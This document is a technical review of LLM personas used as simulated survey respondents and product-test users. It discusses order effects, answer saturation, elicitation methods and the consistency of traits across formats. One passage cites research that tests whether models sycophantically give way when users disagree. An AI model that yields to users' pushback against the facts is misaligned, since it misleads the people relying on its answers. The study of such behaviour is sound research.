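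*share with different answers = (1 − r) × [P(A yes) P(B no) + P(A no) P(B yes)]*

If *r* is 0.4 and the first-position ratings are Gallup's 50% for Clinton and 68% for Gore, the mechanism predicts second-position ratings of 57% for Clinton and 61% for Gore. Gallup found 57% and 60%. The mechanism also predicts that 30% of people would answer differently about the two men in both orders, which satisfies the equality. The predicted share is higher than the actual 22%, probably because people who trust one man are more likely to trust the other, and the simple mechanism doesn't include this.

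Copying generally doesn't explain people's answers well. It predicts larger order effects when the two first-position ratings are further apart, but human data show almost no such relationship (a correlation of 0.04). Copying is much more plausible for a language model, because its first answer is part of the text it is continuing. A model could therefore satisfy the equality for a largely different reason than people do.

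Failing the test, like passing it, leaves many explanations open. Failure rules out the standard quantum model, but a respondent who repeats a yes more readily than a no will usually violate the equality, and so will some broader quantum models.

A more basic problem in Kang's July 2026 audit was that the model was often nearly certain to give one answer. The audit gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, 18 pairs of questions, entered each possible first answer into the conversation, and measured the probability of each second answer. Without a persona, 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated, meaning that one answer had a probability above 99% in more than half of the measurements. Thirteen pairs failed the equality and five passed, but neither result meant much. In one passing pair, the model had a 39% chance of saying yes to both questions in one order and always said no to both in the other. Because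 it never answered the two questions differently, *q* was zero, even though changing the order had changed the probability of a yes to each question by 39 points.

The failures were just as hard to interpret. For one pair, *q* was −0.56 with one assignment of the letters A and B to the answers and +0.92 when the letters were swapped. Four of the 13 lettered pairs passed with one assignment and failed with the other. The audit covers only one small model, so it can't establish how common saturation is, but it shows why researchers should check the spread of a model's answers before comparing their finer structure with that of people's answers.

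Looking inside models confirms that similar order effects can have different causes. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, had 22 open-weight models play survey respondents and fixed their first answer as either yes or no. In every model the first answer shifted the second, and removing a single internal signal eliminated at least 83% of the effect. But the parts of the network that used this signal varied with the model's size and training. In the model that Kang audited, changing only the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) reversed the sign of the mechanism through which the first answer affects the second.

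### Have models gone from reacting too much to reacting too little?

The older and newer results suggest that the typical fault has changed from too much sensitivity to wording to too little. In 2023, a few typos could move a model's answers by 20 points or more, while in 2026 eight of nine models gave the same answer to every paraphrase. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which tests whether recent models give way when a user disagrees, also found very stable answers. In 82.7% of question-model pairs, the model gave the same answer in all 33 attempts, including 12 with the options in reverse order.

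This has too many exceptions to be a general rule. Some old models were already too stable, such as the Llama 2 chat models that reacted less to leading wording than their base versions. Stability also sometimes matches how people respond. *CAPE* (2025) found that reordering the questions in a personality test hardly affected GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, and it hardly affects people either. Reordering did affect Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B.

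Some recent models still react strongly to how a question is asked. In the same sycophancy experiments, changing the order of the options shifted GPT-5 mini's answers by up to 23 points. The questionnaire change described in the last section shifted the answers of GPT-6 Sol's Korean personas on renewable energy by 82 points. Neither experiment had people answer both versions, but shifts that large would be very unusual in a human survey.

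*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 843 Americans with eight small open-weight models, which were given personas with a political party and a housing situation. Both groups rated their support for affordable housing an eighth of a mile from home and two miles from home, in random order. Among people, moving the project closer reduced homeowners' support by 0.285 points more than renters' on a four-point scale. Qwen 2.5 14B produced a similar gap of 0.242 points. But changing which distance came first shifted Qwen's gap by 0.367 points, more than the gap itself, and the human gap by only 0.036.

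Qwen's answers also varied far too little within each group of personas, with about a tenth of the human variance in a typical group, even though they were too sensitive to order. The estimate of the human shift is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about −0.17 to 0.24, and Cai and colleagues didn't test directly whether Qwen's shift was larger.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports a similar contrast in answers to questions about men and women in different professions. Whether the man or the woman came first explained 0.2% of the variation in people's answers, which was not statistically significant. It explained 12% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 27% for GPT-4o. These percentages probably exaggerate the difference between people and models, because even a small shift explains a large share of the variation if a model's answers vary little at random.

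Saturation may account for both faults. If a model's log odds of answering yes are 6, its probability of answering yes is 99.8%. A change in the question's form that lowers the log odds by 2 reduces the probability only to 98.2%, so the model seems not to have reacted. If the log odds start at 1, the same change reduces the probability from 73% to 27%. A model with very definite answers will therefore seem not to react on most questions and will react strongly on the few where it is nearly undecided. People in a real population hold views of many different strengths, so a change in wording changes only some of their answers. If a thousand personas all inherit roughly the same leaning from one model, their answers can all change together.

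The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Tjuatja and colleagues checked whether models' answers shifted more on questions where the models were initially less certain, and found no consistent relationship. Chat models tended to show a weak link in the expected direction, while several base models showed the opposite. The explanation may hold for modern assistants, which have all had the same kind of further training as the chat models, but that would need direct testing.

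The comparison between years is also weak because so much else changed. The 2023 experiment used opinion questions, no personas and one-letter answers. The 2026 experiments used personality items, moral judgements and housing policy, some with personas and some without, and they measured different things. Agreement between paraphrases falls when answers are noisy, but an average shift can be zero however noisy they are. Most of the models in the Artificial Societies tests also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. None of these experiments put the same questions, in the same format, to both old and new models. Answers have probably become less random, but it is much less clear that reactions to question form have become too small.

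### Why a stable answer misleads a test of wording

Excessive stability is a problem for anyone who uses simulated users to choose between wordings, even if it isn't their typical fault. Suppose a team has two versions of a warning about a medicine and asks 1,000 personas whether they would call a doctor after reading each one. If every persona gives the same answer both times, the estimated difference is zero and so is its standard error. This looks like very strong evidence that the wording doesn't matter, but the result would be the same if the wording mattered a great deal to people and the model was insensitive to it. A perfectly stable simulated public would have missed the difference between people's answers to "forbid" and "not allow" questions.

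The team can detect a model that reacts too much by repeating the question in another order and seeing whether the answer changes. This test can't detect a model that reacts too little, because its answers stay the same. Only human answers to both versions can show whether the model should have reacted.

A model can even miss a change in meaning. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Schröder and colleagues edited moral scenarios so that the wording barely changed but the meaning did. People changed their ratings to fit the new meaning, while the models rated both versions nearly the same. The original paper, *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), argues that models fail this way when a scenario goes too far beyond their training data. That would be a particular problem for tests of new products,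 where the two versions often differ by only a few words.

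## How the way of collecting an answer changes the result

After choosing a question and a persona, a researcher must choose an elicitation method, which is a way of getting an answer from the model. Suppose the persona is a 62-year-old retired nurse, and the question is whether she would trust a blunt reply (A) or a cautious one (B).

The simplest method is to sample one option. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, then draws one at random using these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws unlikely tokens. If the model writes B, the researcher records one vote for the cautious reply, then repeats this with other personas and counts the votes.

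Instead of drawing an answer, the researcher can read the first-token probabilities, which are the probabilities that the reply begins with A or B. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used these in the census experiment. A third method is a stated distribution, where the model writes out percentages, such as 30% for A and 70% for B. The prompt can ask about the nurse, people like her or the whole population. Finally, the model can answer in free text, which a person, a model or a formula then converts into an option or a point on a scale.

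A result of 70% means different things depending on how the answer was collected. If 70 of 100 personas choose the cautious reply, 70% is a share of choices. A first-token probability of 0.7 measures the model's uncertainty about its next token, which depends partly on the persona and partly on how the model tends to begin its replies. If the model writes "70%" when asked about a population, it is estimating a population share without simulating individual choices.

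The way an answer is collected matters even when a model's estimate of the group is exactly right. Suppose 70% of retired nurses prefer the cautious reply, B. The best guess for any one nurse is B, which is right 70% of the time, but a panel built from best guesses is unanimous and overstates the share by 30 points. If the model instead draws B with probability 0.7 for each nurse, the share comes out right, but the draws match individual nurses only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. When a persona leaves out whatever makes nurses disagree, single choices can't be best for both predicting individual nurses and estimating the share.

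### When the first token and the written answer disagree

First-token probabilities were popular in early research because one run of the model gives a probability for every answer option. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested whether these probabilities match the model's written answers. They put 414 opinion questions to six instruction-tuned models, with the options in ten different orders, and compared the most probable first letter with the answer in the full reply. The two differed 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for the larger Llama 2 70B.

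A chat model may begin with "Sure" or decline to answer, and then the most probable letter has no bearing on its reply. Llama 2 7B refused about half the questions, but refusals explained only part of the mismatch between the most probable letters and the written answers. When the prompt's sample answer was "Answer: C", C was the most probable first letter for Llama 2 70B about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only asked it to start with a letter. The model's written answers were spread more evenly.

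In five of the six models, shuffling the options also changed the written answers less than the first-token answers. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), again found written answers more robust in models where the two methods disagreed. Reading only the first token may therefore explain some of the bias toward option A in instruction-tuned models in the census experiment, but not the bias in base models, which don't open with pleasantries or refusals.

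### Which method comes closest to people

In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) used eight elicitation methods to collect 32 million simulated responses from ten open-weight models, then compared them with real answers. The human data covered how Americans voted in 2016, how Germans voted in 2017 and 2025, and seven questions about social change in the United States. The researchers built a persona from each respondent's details and varied the order and labels of the answer options.

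Three of the methods read token probabilities. Three others restricted the model's output, one to a valid option, one to reasoning followed by a valid option, and one to a probability for every option. In the last two, the model wrote freely and then classified its own text, in one case as a single option and in the other as a distribution over the options.

The restricted single choice predicted individual votes best. Its F1 scores were 0.15 to 0.24 higher than those of first-token probabilities in the three election surveys. (The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and gives each party equal weight, so a model can't do well by always naming the largest party.) Stated distributions came closest to the real distribution of answers within groups, such as women or people from one state, in three of the four surveys. This is roughly the split we would expect from the arithmetic about nurses.

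The method also affected how much the answers changed with the format. In the largest models, agreement between answers given under different orders and labels was 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.74 with the restricted choice, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Having the model reason first brought no consistent improvement.

The prompt told the model that it was a political scientist predicting a person's response, and did not ask it to answer as that person. The ranking of methods could be different for simulated users, where the model plays the person.

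### Saturation and its remedies

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, first tested models on coin flips rather than opinions. They told the models how often a biased coin lands heads and asked for a flip. The first-token probabilities were far from the stated odds. When the models wrote out 30 flips in a row or stated the distribution directly, their answers were much closer to those odds.

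The same thing happened with surveys. The researchers asked models to represent groups such as Democrats, and measured error as the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the human distribution. GPT-4's error was 0.55 with first-token probabilities, 0.28 with a sequence of 30 answers and 0.23 with a stated distribution. The first-token probabilities were less accurate than an even split across the options, which would have had an error of 0.36. Making them less extreme cut GPT-4's error to 0.27, which suggests that the extreme values had hidden useful information. The same correction barely helped Llama 3 70B.

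Sampling doesn't avoid the problem. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. On some of their tests, raising the temperature couldn't produce a 70:30 split. Temperature divides the log odds between two answers, which were about 14 on those tests, and a 70:30 split needs log odds of 0.85. That would take a temperature of nearly 17, but the maximum setting is 2.

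They then gave GPT-4o personas with six demographic details and asked each one the same opinion question 50 times. In 57% of cases, all 50 answers were identical. One person might well give the same answer each time if they could forget having been asked, but six details describe thousands of people who disagree with one another, and in those cases the model gave them all the same opinion. Across 100 questions, the persona panel's error was 0.46, compared with 0.22 for a single request for the population's distribution without personas.

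Post-training appears to make saturation worse. In the OLMo 2 family, the error on simple sampling tasks rose at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.44 at the end. One remedy is therefore to use base models. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had base and post-trained models play interviewees and answer 59 economic questions in free text. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the base model's error was 0.27 and the post-trained model's was 0.43. When the models estimated the distribution of answers directly, the post-trained model did better, with an error of 0.19 against the base model's 0.22.

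The base model's 0.27 was no better than an even split on this measure, although its wrong answers tended to be closer to the right ones on the scale. It also better preserved the pattern of differences between groups. Post-trained models roughly doubled those differences, while base models shrank them to about 70%. Companies don't release the base versions of their strongest models, so most teams can't use this remedy with them.

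Teams that need a separate answer from each persona can instead vary the order of options and the wording of the question between calls, as Jang, Kim and Lee suggest. This reduced the panel's error by 21%. However, the added variety comes from format effects, not from differences between people. An overconfident model will usually fit human data better when its answers are spread out, even if the wrong personas' answers change.

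### Options that nobody chooses

Saturation is especially easy to see in questions that let people check all the answers that apply. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) tested panels of up to 500 personas, each described only by gender, age, region and education. Doudkin works for Minds AI Labs and discloses a commercial interest in simulated panels, though the experiments used other companies' models and the results undermine the industry's usual way of validating its products.

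Each persona answered every question in two separate calls. In one call it listed the options that applied, and in the other it gave each option a probability from 0 to 100. The main results cover a US question on media use (5 options, three models), a US question on life events (13 options, five models), and a German question on important issues (16 options, three models). Counting each option once per model gives 15 + 65 + 48 = 128 option slots.

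When the personas listed options, 66 of the 128 slots got no votes, but no slot was empty when they gave probabilities. In the listed answers, two of the five models produced panels in which nobody had visited an emergency room, although 22% of real respondents had. For two of the three models, no simulated German named immigration as an important issue, while 23% of real Germans did.

The accuracy results are better evidence than that last figure, because a single persona giving an option a 1% chance is enough to stop that option from counting as empty. On the two US questions, using probabilities lowered the average error by 4.5 to 7.3 percentage points in all eight comparisons. The error is the gap between the simulated and real percentage choosing an option, averaged over the options.

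On the German question the result reversed for two of the three models:

| Average error, in points | Listed options | Raw probabilities | Probabilities scaled to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.3 | 26.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.0 | 35.5 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 11.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |

The German survey let people name at most two issues, and they named 1.9 on average. Claude Haiku's probabilities implied 6.2 issues per persona, and GPT-4o mini's implied 7.6. The models seem to have judged each issue separately, as if asked whether the person cared about it. Doudkin corrected this by scaling down each persona's probabilities proportionally so they added up to no more than 200%. For example, if they had added up to 620%, an 80% chance of naming immigration became 26%.

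After this correction, probabilities beat listed options for all three models. Doudkin chose the correction after seeing the reversal. The German question also used unofficial translations, unlike the others. The excess total explains the large errors, but the experiment can't show that the two-answer limit caused the excess.

### A panel compared with no panel

Doudkin also asked the models directly what percentage of the population would choose each option, without any personas. Across nine combinations of question and model, the average error was 6.27 points, compared with 12.39 for the panels that listed options. The direct question was more accurate in all nine. Averaging the answers from 20 requests made little difference, since a single request had an error of 6.45 points.

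The panels' average error fell to 5.34 when they gave probabilities and respected the two-answer limit, so this doesn't show that personas are useless. But a close match to published percentages is weak evidence that a panel simulates people, because a model can produce that match without simulating anybody.

The models may also have seen the published figures in training. To test them on something new, Doudkin calculated unpublished results on life events for three narrow demographic groups. Repeating the national percentages gave an error of 7.0 points, which was lower than the 7.5 for the direct question and the 7.7 for the panels, even when the better panel method was used in each comparison.

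An exploratory analysis of 30 more groups suggests that the panels went wrong on the overall level of each option, which was off by about 4.5 points. Their probabilities were fairly good at showing which groups would be above or below average on an option. Real data from ten groups corrected much of the error in level. In the remaining groups, the error fell from 6.1 to 4.4 points for one model and from 5.1 to 2.8 for another, compared with 4.9 for the national percentages.

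### Turning free text into a rating

Asking a model for a number can lose information in a different way. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) simulated 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans had rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to buy a proposed personal care product. Most of the real ratings were 4 or 5, but GPT-4o, given demographic personas and asked for a number, almost always answered 3. The researchers work for PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, so the companies that developed the paper's semantic similarity method also evaluated it.

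They then let the personas answer in a sentence or two, and converted the text into ratings by semantic similarity. The method uses five anchor statements, one for each point on the scale, ranging from a purchase being unlikely to being likely. An embedding model turns the answer and each anchor into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the similarity *s* between two lists is the cosine of the angle between them. The probability of rating *r* is:

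*p<sub>r</sub> = (s<sub>r</sub> − s<sub>min</sub>) / Σ<sub>k</sub> (s<sub>k</sub> − s<sub>min</sub>)*

Suppose an answer's similarities to the five anchors are 0.70, 0.72, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.78. Subtracting the smallest leaves 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08. Dividing each by their total, 0.25, gives probabilities of 0%, 8%, 20%, 40% and 32%, for an average rating of 3.96. Without the subtraction, the five probabilities would be almost equal. The researchers repeated this with six sets of anchors and averaged the results.

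They also tried having the model rate its own text. These are the results for GPT-4o when it saw an image of the product description:

| Method | Match to the spread of human ratings | Ranking of products |
|---|---|---|
| Direct number | 0.26 | 82% |
| Free text, rated by the model | 0.72 | 85% |
| Free text, matched to anchors | 0.88 | 90% |

The match score is 1 minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so 1 is a perfect match. The ranking score is the correlation between simulated and human average ratings, as a percentage of the correlation between two random halves of the human sample. Even the human halves didn't agree perfectly, because people's average ratings differed little between products.

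Asking the model directly for a number therefore hid the spread of ratings far more than it hid the order of the products. The model's occasional 2s and 4s were enough to rank the products fairly well. Free text did not always improve the ranking. When GPT-4o saw only a written description of the product, direct numbers scored 90% on ranking and similarity matching of free text scored 83%, although free text still matched the spread of ratings much better.

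Some of the realistic spread also comes from the formula. In the worked example, the formula turned one sentence into four different ratings, so a thousand personas repeating that sentence would produce the same realistic spread. A closer match to the human spread therefore doesn't show that the personas disagree with one another as people do.

The wording of the anchors also affects the result. Maier and colleagues adjusted theirs by hand to suit the same 57 surveys, so it is uncertain how well the method works on other surveys. In small tests, Vera Pichardo's *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) found that anchors in everyday language gave the expected rating 29 percentage points more often than anchors in formal survey language. Similarity matching gave exactly the expected rating 65% to 77% of the time, compared with 83% to 87% when a language model rated the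 text directly. This doesn't contradict Maier and colleagues' results, because errors on individual texts can cancel out in a distribution.

### A truer answer or a better fit?

Maier and colleagues argue that many failures of simulated respondents come from asking for numbers rather than from the models. Their strongest evidence is that the language model ranked products better than a conventional statistical model, which scored 65% after training on half of the surveys. The products were hypothetical and the ratings came from a company's own research, so the language model probably hadn't memorised the results. Its free-text answers must therefore contain some information about what people find appealing.

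A good fit to the distribution is much less informative. When the researchers removed the demographic details from Gemini 2.0 Flash's personas, the match to the human distribution rose to 0.91, but the ranking score fell from 92% to about 50%, even with the best set of anchors. Without those details, the model gave uniformly positive ratings, which fit a survey where people liked nearly everything. A team that checked only the distribution would have chosen the version that was worse at telling products apart.

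Stated distributions raise a similar doubt. When Meister and colleagues had people guess how various groups would answer, the participants' average error was 0.25, compared with 0.20 for GPT-4. The researchers point out that nobody would base social science on participants' guesses about other people. A good guess may still be useful to a team that only needs a population share, but it can't supply the individual behaviour that an interactive user simulator needs.

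Doudkin looked for individual information more directly by generating lists of chosen options from the personas' probabilities and comparing the combinations with real people's. If the probabilities contained information about individuals, shuffling them among the personas should have made the combinations less realistic. Shuffling made them only slightly less realistic on the life events question and more realistic on the media question. This suggests that the probabilities contained little information about which persona would choose which options, whatever they captured about the population.

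Even when models predict individual people's answers with some success, the explanation can be as simple as similarity between the survey's sentences. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, had three models fill in people's missing survey answers and compared them with a formula that used only this similarity. The models beat the formula on a public survey about automated vehicles. They did no better than the formula on an unpublished survey about light electric vehicles, with only a fifth of each person's answers known.

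Simulated answers can also be checked by comparing the reasons given for them with people's own reasons. In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, Pandey and Jajoo (2026) asked 94 Indian women to rate three sunscreens and explain their ratings. Pandey and Jajoo, who work for the company Kairosity, used similarity matching for some of their simulations. The women's reasons substantially improved predictions of what they would buy. The simulated reasons sounded plausible but often repeated claims from the product description. A low rating might mean that the sunscreen costs too much or that its texture is wrong for daily use, so a simulated panel that matches the rating but not the reason could lead a company to change the wrong thing.

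## Whether answers in different formats agree on the same trait

If a simulated user expresses a trait, the trait should appear in its answers to more than one kind of question. An assertive persona should rate itself as assertive on a questionnaire, choose the assertive option in a described situation, and write about speaking up when asked for an example. A tendency to pick option A can't easily produce this agreement, because essay questions have no lettered options.

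Psychologists have checked questionnaires for people this way since 1959, when Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced the multitrait-multimethod design. Researchers measure several traits, each in several formats, and compare the correlations between all the scores. Suppose 200 personas rate their own assertiveness and curiosity, then choose what to do in scenarios that test the same two traits. The correlations across personas might be:

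| | Assertiveness, ratings | Curiosity, ratings | Assertiveness, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity, ratings | 0.30 | | |
| Assertiveness, scenarios | **0.60** | 0.10 | |
| Curiosity, scenarios | 0.15 | **0.55** | 0.25 |

The bold figures compare a trait with itself in the other format. In simplified form, Campbell and Fiske's criteria require them to be:

1. clearly above zero;
2. higher than the correlations between different traits in different formats (0.10 and 0.15);
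3. higher than the correlations between different traits in the same format (0.30 and 0.25).

The third criterion is that answers about the same trait in different formats should correlate more strongly than answers about different traits in the same format. If some personas agreed with every statement, they would rate themselves as both assertive and curious, which would raise the 0.30 correlation even if the traits were unrelated.

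The equation in the first section treats an answer as the sum of a construct (here, a trait), a format effect and noise. If these three parts are unrelated, the average of the bold figures in the table, about 0.58, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from the trait. Different traits correlate at 0.275 on average in the same format and at 0.125 in different formats, and the difference, 0.15, is the share that comes from format. The answers of these imaginary personas therefore differ mostly because of their traits.

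Correlations detect formats that change which personas score higher than others, but not a shift that affects all personas equally. If one format raised every persona's score by a full point, none of the figures in the table would change. Much of the scale-reversal effect in Phi-3-mini is a shift of this kind.

### The same personas in three formats

Zhang, Tan and colleagues at Tencent and two universities applied the design to simulated users in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026). They measured six facets of personality: assertiveness, respectfulness, productiveness, emotional volatility, intellectual curiosity and creative imagination. Four open-weight models played 75 well-documented personas (40 fictional characters and 35 public figures) and 200 anonymous chatbot users. Each anonymous persona came from a single conversation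 in WildChat or LMSYS, two public collections of chatbot conversations.

The personas first rated themselves on 18 statements, five times in shuffled order. They then chose actions in 30 everyday situations, where each option had a fixed score. Finally, they answered 18 open questions about their behaviour, and another model scored their answers against a written guide.

The same facet correlated across formats at 0.73 on average for the documented personas, 0.69 for the WildChat personas and 0.61 for the LMSYS personas. The researchers tested the three criteria separately for each facet, pair of formats, model and way of describing the persona. All three held in 68% of tests on the documented personas, 75% on WildChat and 63% on LMSYS. Nearly all the failures occurred because facets weren't distinct enough from one another, since 99% of the tests on documented personas met the first criterion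 but only 79% met the second and 71% the third.

Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test in all three datasets. Creative imagination met the third criterion in only 18% of its tests on documented personas. This may be partly because creative imagination and intellectual curiosity both belong to the broader trait of open-mindedness, so they should correlate in any format. But the personas' self-ratings of imagination also matched their scenario choices much better when the prompt listed their traits (0.91) than when it didn't (0.48 to 0.59), so most descriptions probably contained little information about how imaginative the person was.

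Zhang and colleagues also calculated a concordance coefficient, which works like a correlation but falls when two sets of scores differ in average or spread. Between the WildChat personas' self-ratings and open answers, the correlation was 0.67 but the concordance was only 0.49. A team could therefore find roughly the same personas most assertive in both formats and still get different answers about how assertive they are.

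These results are good evidence that the answers reflect an underlying construct and not only the question format. They don't show that it is the right construct, because the same model produced all three sets of answers. If the model stereotypes a persona as rude, the persona will be rude in every format, whatever the real person is like.

The documented personas can be partly checked against votes on their traits by visitors to a website called the Personality Database. The personas' self-ratings correlated with the votes at 0.62, their scenario choices at 0.57 and their open answers at 0.52. When the prompt contained only quotations, or a description based on them, the correlation between self-ratings and votes fell to about 0.30. But with quotations alone, self-ratings correlated with scenario choices at 0.68 for fictional characters and 0.81 for public figures. The model's answers evidently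 reflected a consistent personality based on the quotations, but it often differed from the one voters saw.

The votes are noisy and cover broad traits instead of facets, so measurement error explains some of this gap. There is no check for the anonymous personas, because none of the real users took the questionnaire.

### Models answering as themselves

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found no agreement between two answer formats when models had no persona to play. The 25 models rated 240 statements about their own habits and chose between possible replies in 60 scenarios. Both formats covered the same 12 tendencies, including hedging, long-windedness and refusing requests. If the formats agreed, models that rated themselves as more long-winded would also choose longer replies more often. The average correlation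 between the two formats was −0.07.

The models' self-ratings also had little relation to their behavior. Contreras collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them. The average correlation between a model's self-rating and people's ratings of its replies was 0.09. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself almost two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated its replies slightly more guarded than average. The only sizeable correlation was for verbosity, at 0.40, and with only 25 models, that could also be chance.

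The persona is the most likely explanation for the contrast with Zhang and colleagues' results. When a prompt describes someone as quarrelsome, that description appears in every format and pushes all the answers in the same direction. A model answering as itself has no such description. Its self-ratings may mostly reflect how its developer trained it to talk about itself, which might not match how it picks a reply.

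Zhang and colleagues' comparison of descriptions fits this explanation, because agreement between formats depended on how clearly the prompt pointed to a set of traits. For each documented persona, they correlated its six self-ratings with its six scores in the other formats. The average correlation was 0.92 when the prompt listed the persona's traits, 0.85 when it gave only a famous name, and 0.74 when it gave only quotations. Thousands of words from an encyclopedia, with the name removed, produced lower agreement (0.81) than the name alone.

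But the two experiments differ in other ways that could matter. Sheldon Cooper and a head of state probably differ far more in personality than two commercial assistants do, and correlations shrink when the subjects being compared are alike. Contreras also used only five scenarios per tendency, so those scores may have been noisy. Settling the question would take an experiment in which the same models answer the same items with and without a persona.

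If the explanation is right, answers in different formats will agree most on traits included in the persona and less on those left out. This is a problem for product tests, because personas rarely include what the team wants to know. For example, a persona might describe a cautious retired nurse but not how much she trusts a particular chatbot reply.

Contreras also found a problem with using a model as the judge. For responsiveness, self-ratings correlated at 0.53 with other language models' scores of the replies and at 0.18 with people's scores. The difference was only just significant, but it is a reason for caution about Zhang and colleagues' open answers, which a model scored. The model's scoring can't explain their main result, because the scenario choices needed no judge and agreed with the self-ratings more closely than the open answers did.

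### Reversed statements

Most questionnaires contain a smaller test of the same kind: reverse-keyed items, which are statements that someone high in the trait should reject. On a scale measuring openness to change, "I usually resist new ideas" is reverse-keyed, so a researcher scores an answer of 2 out of 5 as 6 − 2 = 4. A person who welcomes change might answer 4 to the positive statements and 2 to the reversed ones, for an average raw answer of 3, the midpoint. Someone who answers 4 to both kinds averages 4, which shows only a willingness to agree. The average raw answer to a balanced set, with equal numbers of both kinds, therefore measures acquiescence. The contradictory answers that Scout and Qwen gave to opposite statements would raise this average.

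Mantas Lukauskas and Viktorija Šarkauskaitė used reverse-keyed items in two audits of simulated respondents. Their human data come from 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 items, 13 of them reverse-keyed, about their attitudes to change at work, their engagement with those changes, their engagement with work in general, and their performance. In the first audit, *Plausible but Not Valid* (August 2026), 37 models played 100 of these employees, using eleven details about each one, such as age, education, position and the size of the organisation.

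The models generally handled the reversed statements correctly. In all 31 retested models, personas who agreed more with the positive items agreed less with the reversed ones. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, was only slightly higher than in people, by about a quarter of a human standard deviation on average.

The second audit, *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), followed in October with 47 text-generating models and showed that this average combines two large, opposite differences. The typical model agreed with positive statements much less than people did (by 1.20 human standard deviations of the acquiescence measure) and with reversed statements much more (by 1.40), so the two nearly cancel. The personas stayed close to the middle of the scale rather than agreeing with everything. They chose the midpoint 38% of the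 time, compared with 21% for people, and the end points 3% of the time, compared with 27%.

Researchers can also score reversed items incorrectly. In the first published version of the August audit, the models' answers to the 13 items were not reversed before being compared with people's. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė corrected this in October, which changed the ranking of the models but not their main conclusion.

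More detailed personas may not remove the difficulty with wording. In *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues gave three models the transcripts of interviews with 19 staff members of after-school programmes and had them fill in a questionnaire on why each person exercised. The models made larger errors on negatively worded items. The researchers attributed this to the models' weak grasp of emotion, and some of the items do concern feelings such as guilt, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reversed wording.

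### When answers agree too well

Psychologists usually want the items of a scale to agree with one another, and they measure this with Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r*, a standard version is:

*alpha = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)*

In the October audit, the typical alpha was 0.81 for real employees and 0.88 for simulated ones. With five items, those alphas correspond to average correlations of 0.46 and 0.59 between items. Higher alphas are usually taken to mean less noise, so by that reading the simulated data are better.

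But alpha rises whenever answers to the items correlate, whatever the reason. It will rise if every answer follows from a single impression of the persona as a good or bad employee. Real people are more mixed. An employee can be full of energy but dislike the latest reorganisation, or do excellent work but find it dull. When simulated answers are more consistent than human ones, the model has probably left out some of this variety.

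In the audits, simulated answers were more strongly correlated with one another than human answers were. Across all 68 items, the average correlation between two items was 0.36 for the typical text-generating model and 0.25 for the 100 real employees it played. A single underlying dimension accounted for 49% of the variation in the simulated answers and 33% in the human ones. The simulated data also exaggerated the links between constructs. In people, better attitudes to change went with better performance partly because they went with higher engagement, an indirect effect of 0.16. For the typical model in the first audit, this effect was 0.42. In the October audit, the typical model showed significant results for two of the seven indirect effects for which the human data gave no clear evidence.

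A product team could be misled in the same way. If personas that rate an assistant as polite also say they trust it and plan to keep using it, the team might work on politeness to increase trust and use. But the pattern may come from one favourable impression that affects every answer.

In Contreras's results, the self-rating scales had alphas of at least 0.93, but most of the scores were almost unrelated to how the models behaved. High internal consistency shows that a scale's items measure the same thing, but it doesn't show what they measure.

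Factor analysis gives a more detailed picture, by finding groups of items that rise and fall together. The work-engagement questionnaire, for instance, should yield three factors: vigour, dedication and absorption. Each item has a loading on each factor, which measures how closely the two are linked. Researchers can compare the loadings *x* in human data with the loadings *y* in simulated data using Tucker's congruence coefficient:

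*φ = Σ x y / √(Σ x² · Σ y²)*

A φ of 1 means that the loadings have the same pattern. Values above about 0.85 normally count as a fair match, but this threshold can be much too low. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė shuffled the item labels in the simulated data, which destroys any real match, and recalculated φ. For work engagement, the shuffled data still averaged 0.76, because searching for the best pairing of factors usually finds some similarity by chance. The models averaged 0.86, and 10 of the 37 did no better than chance.

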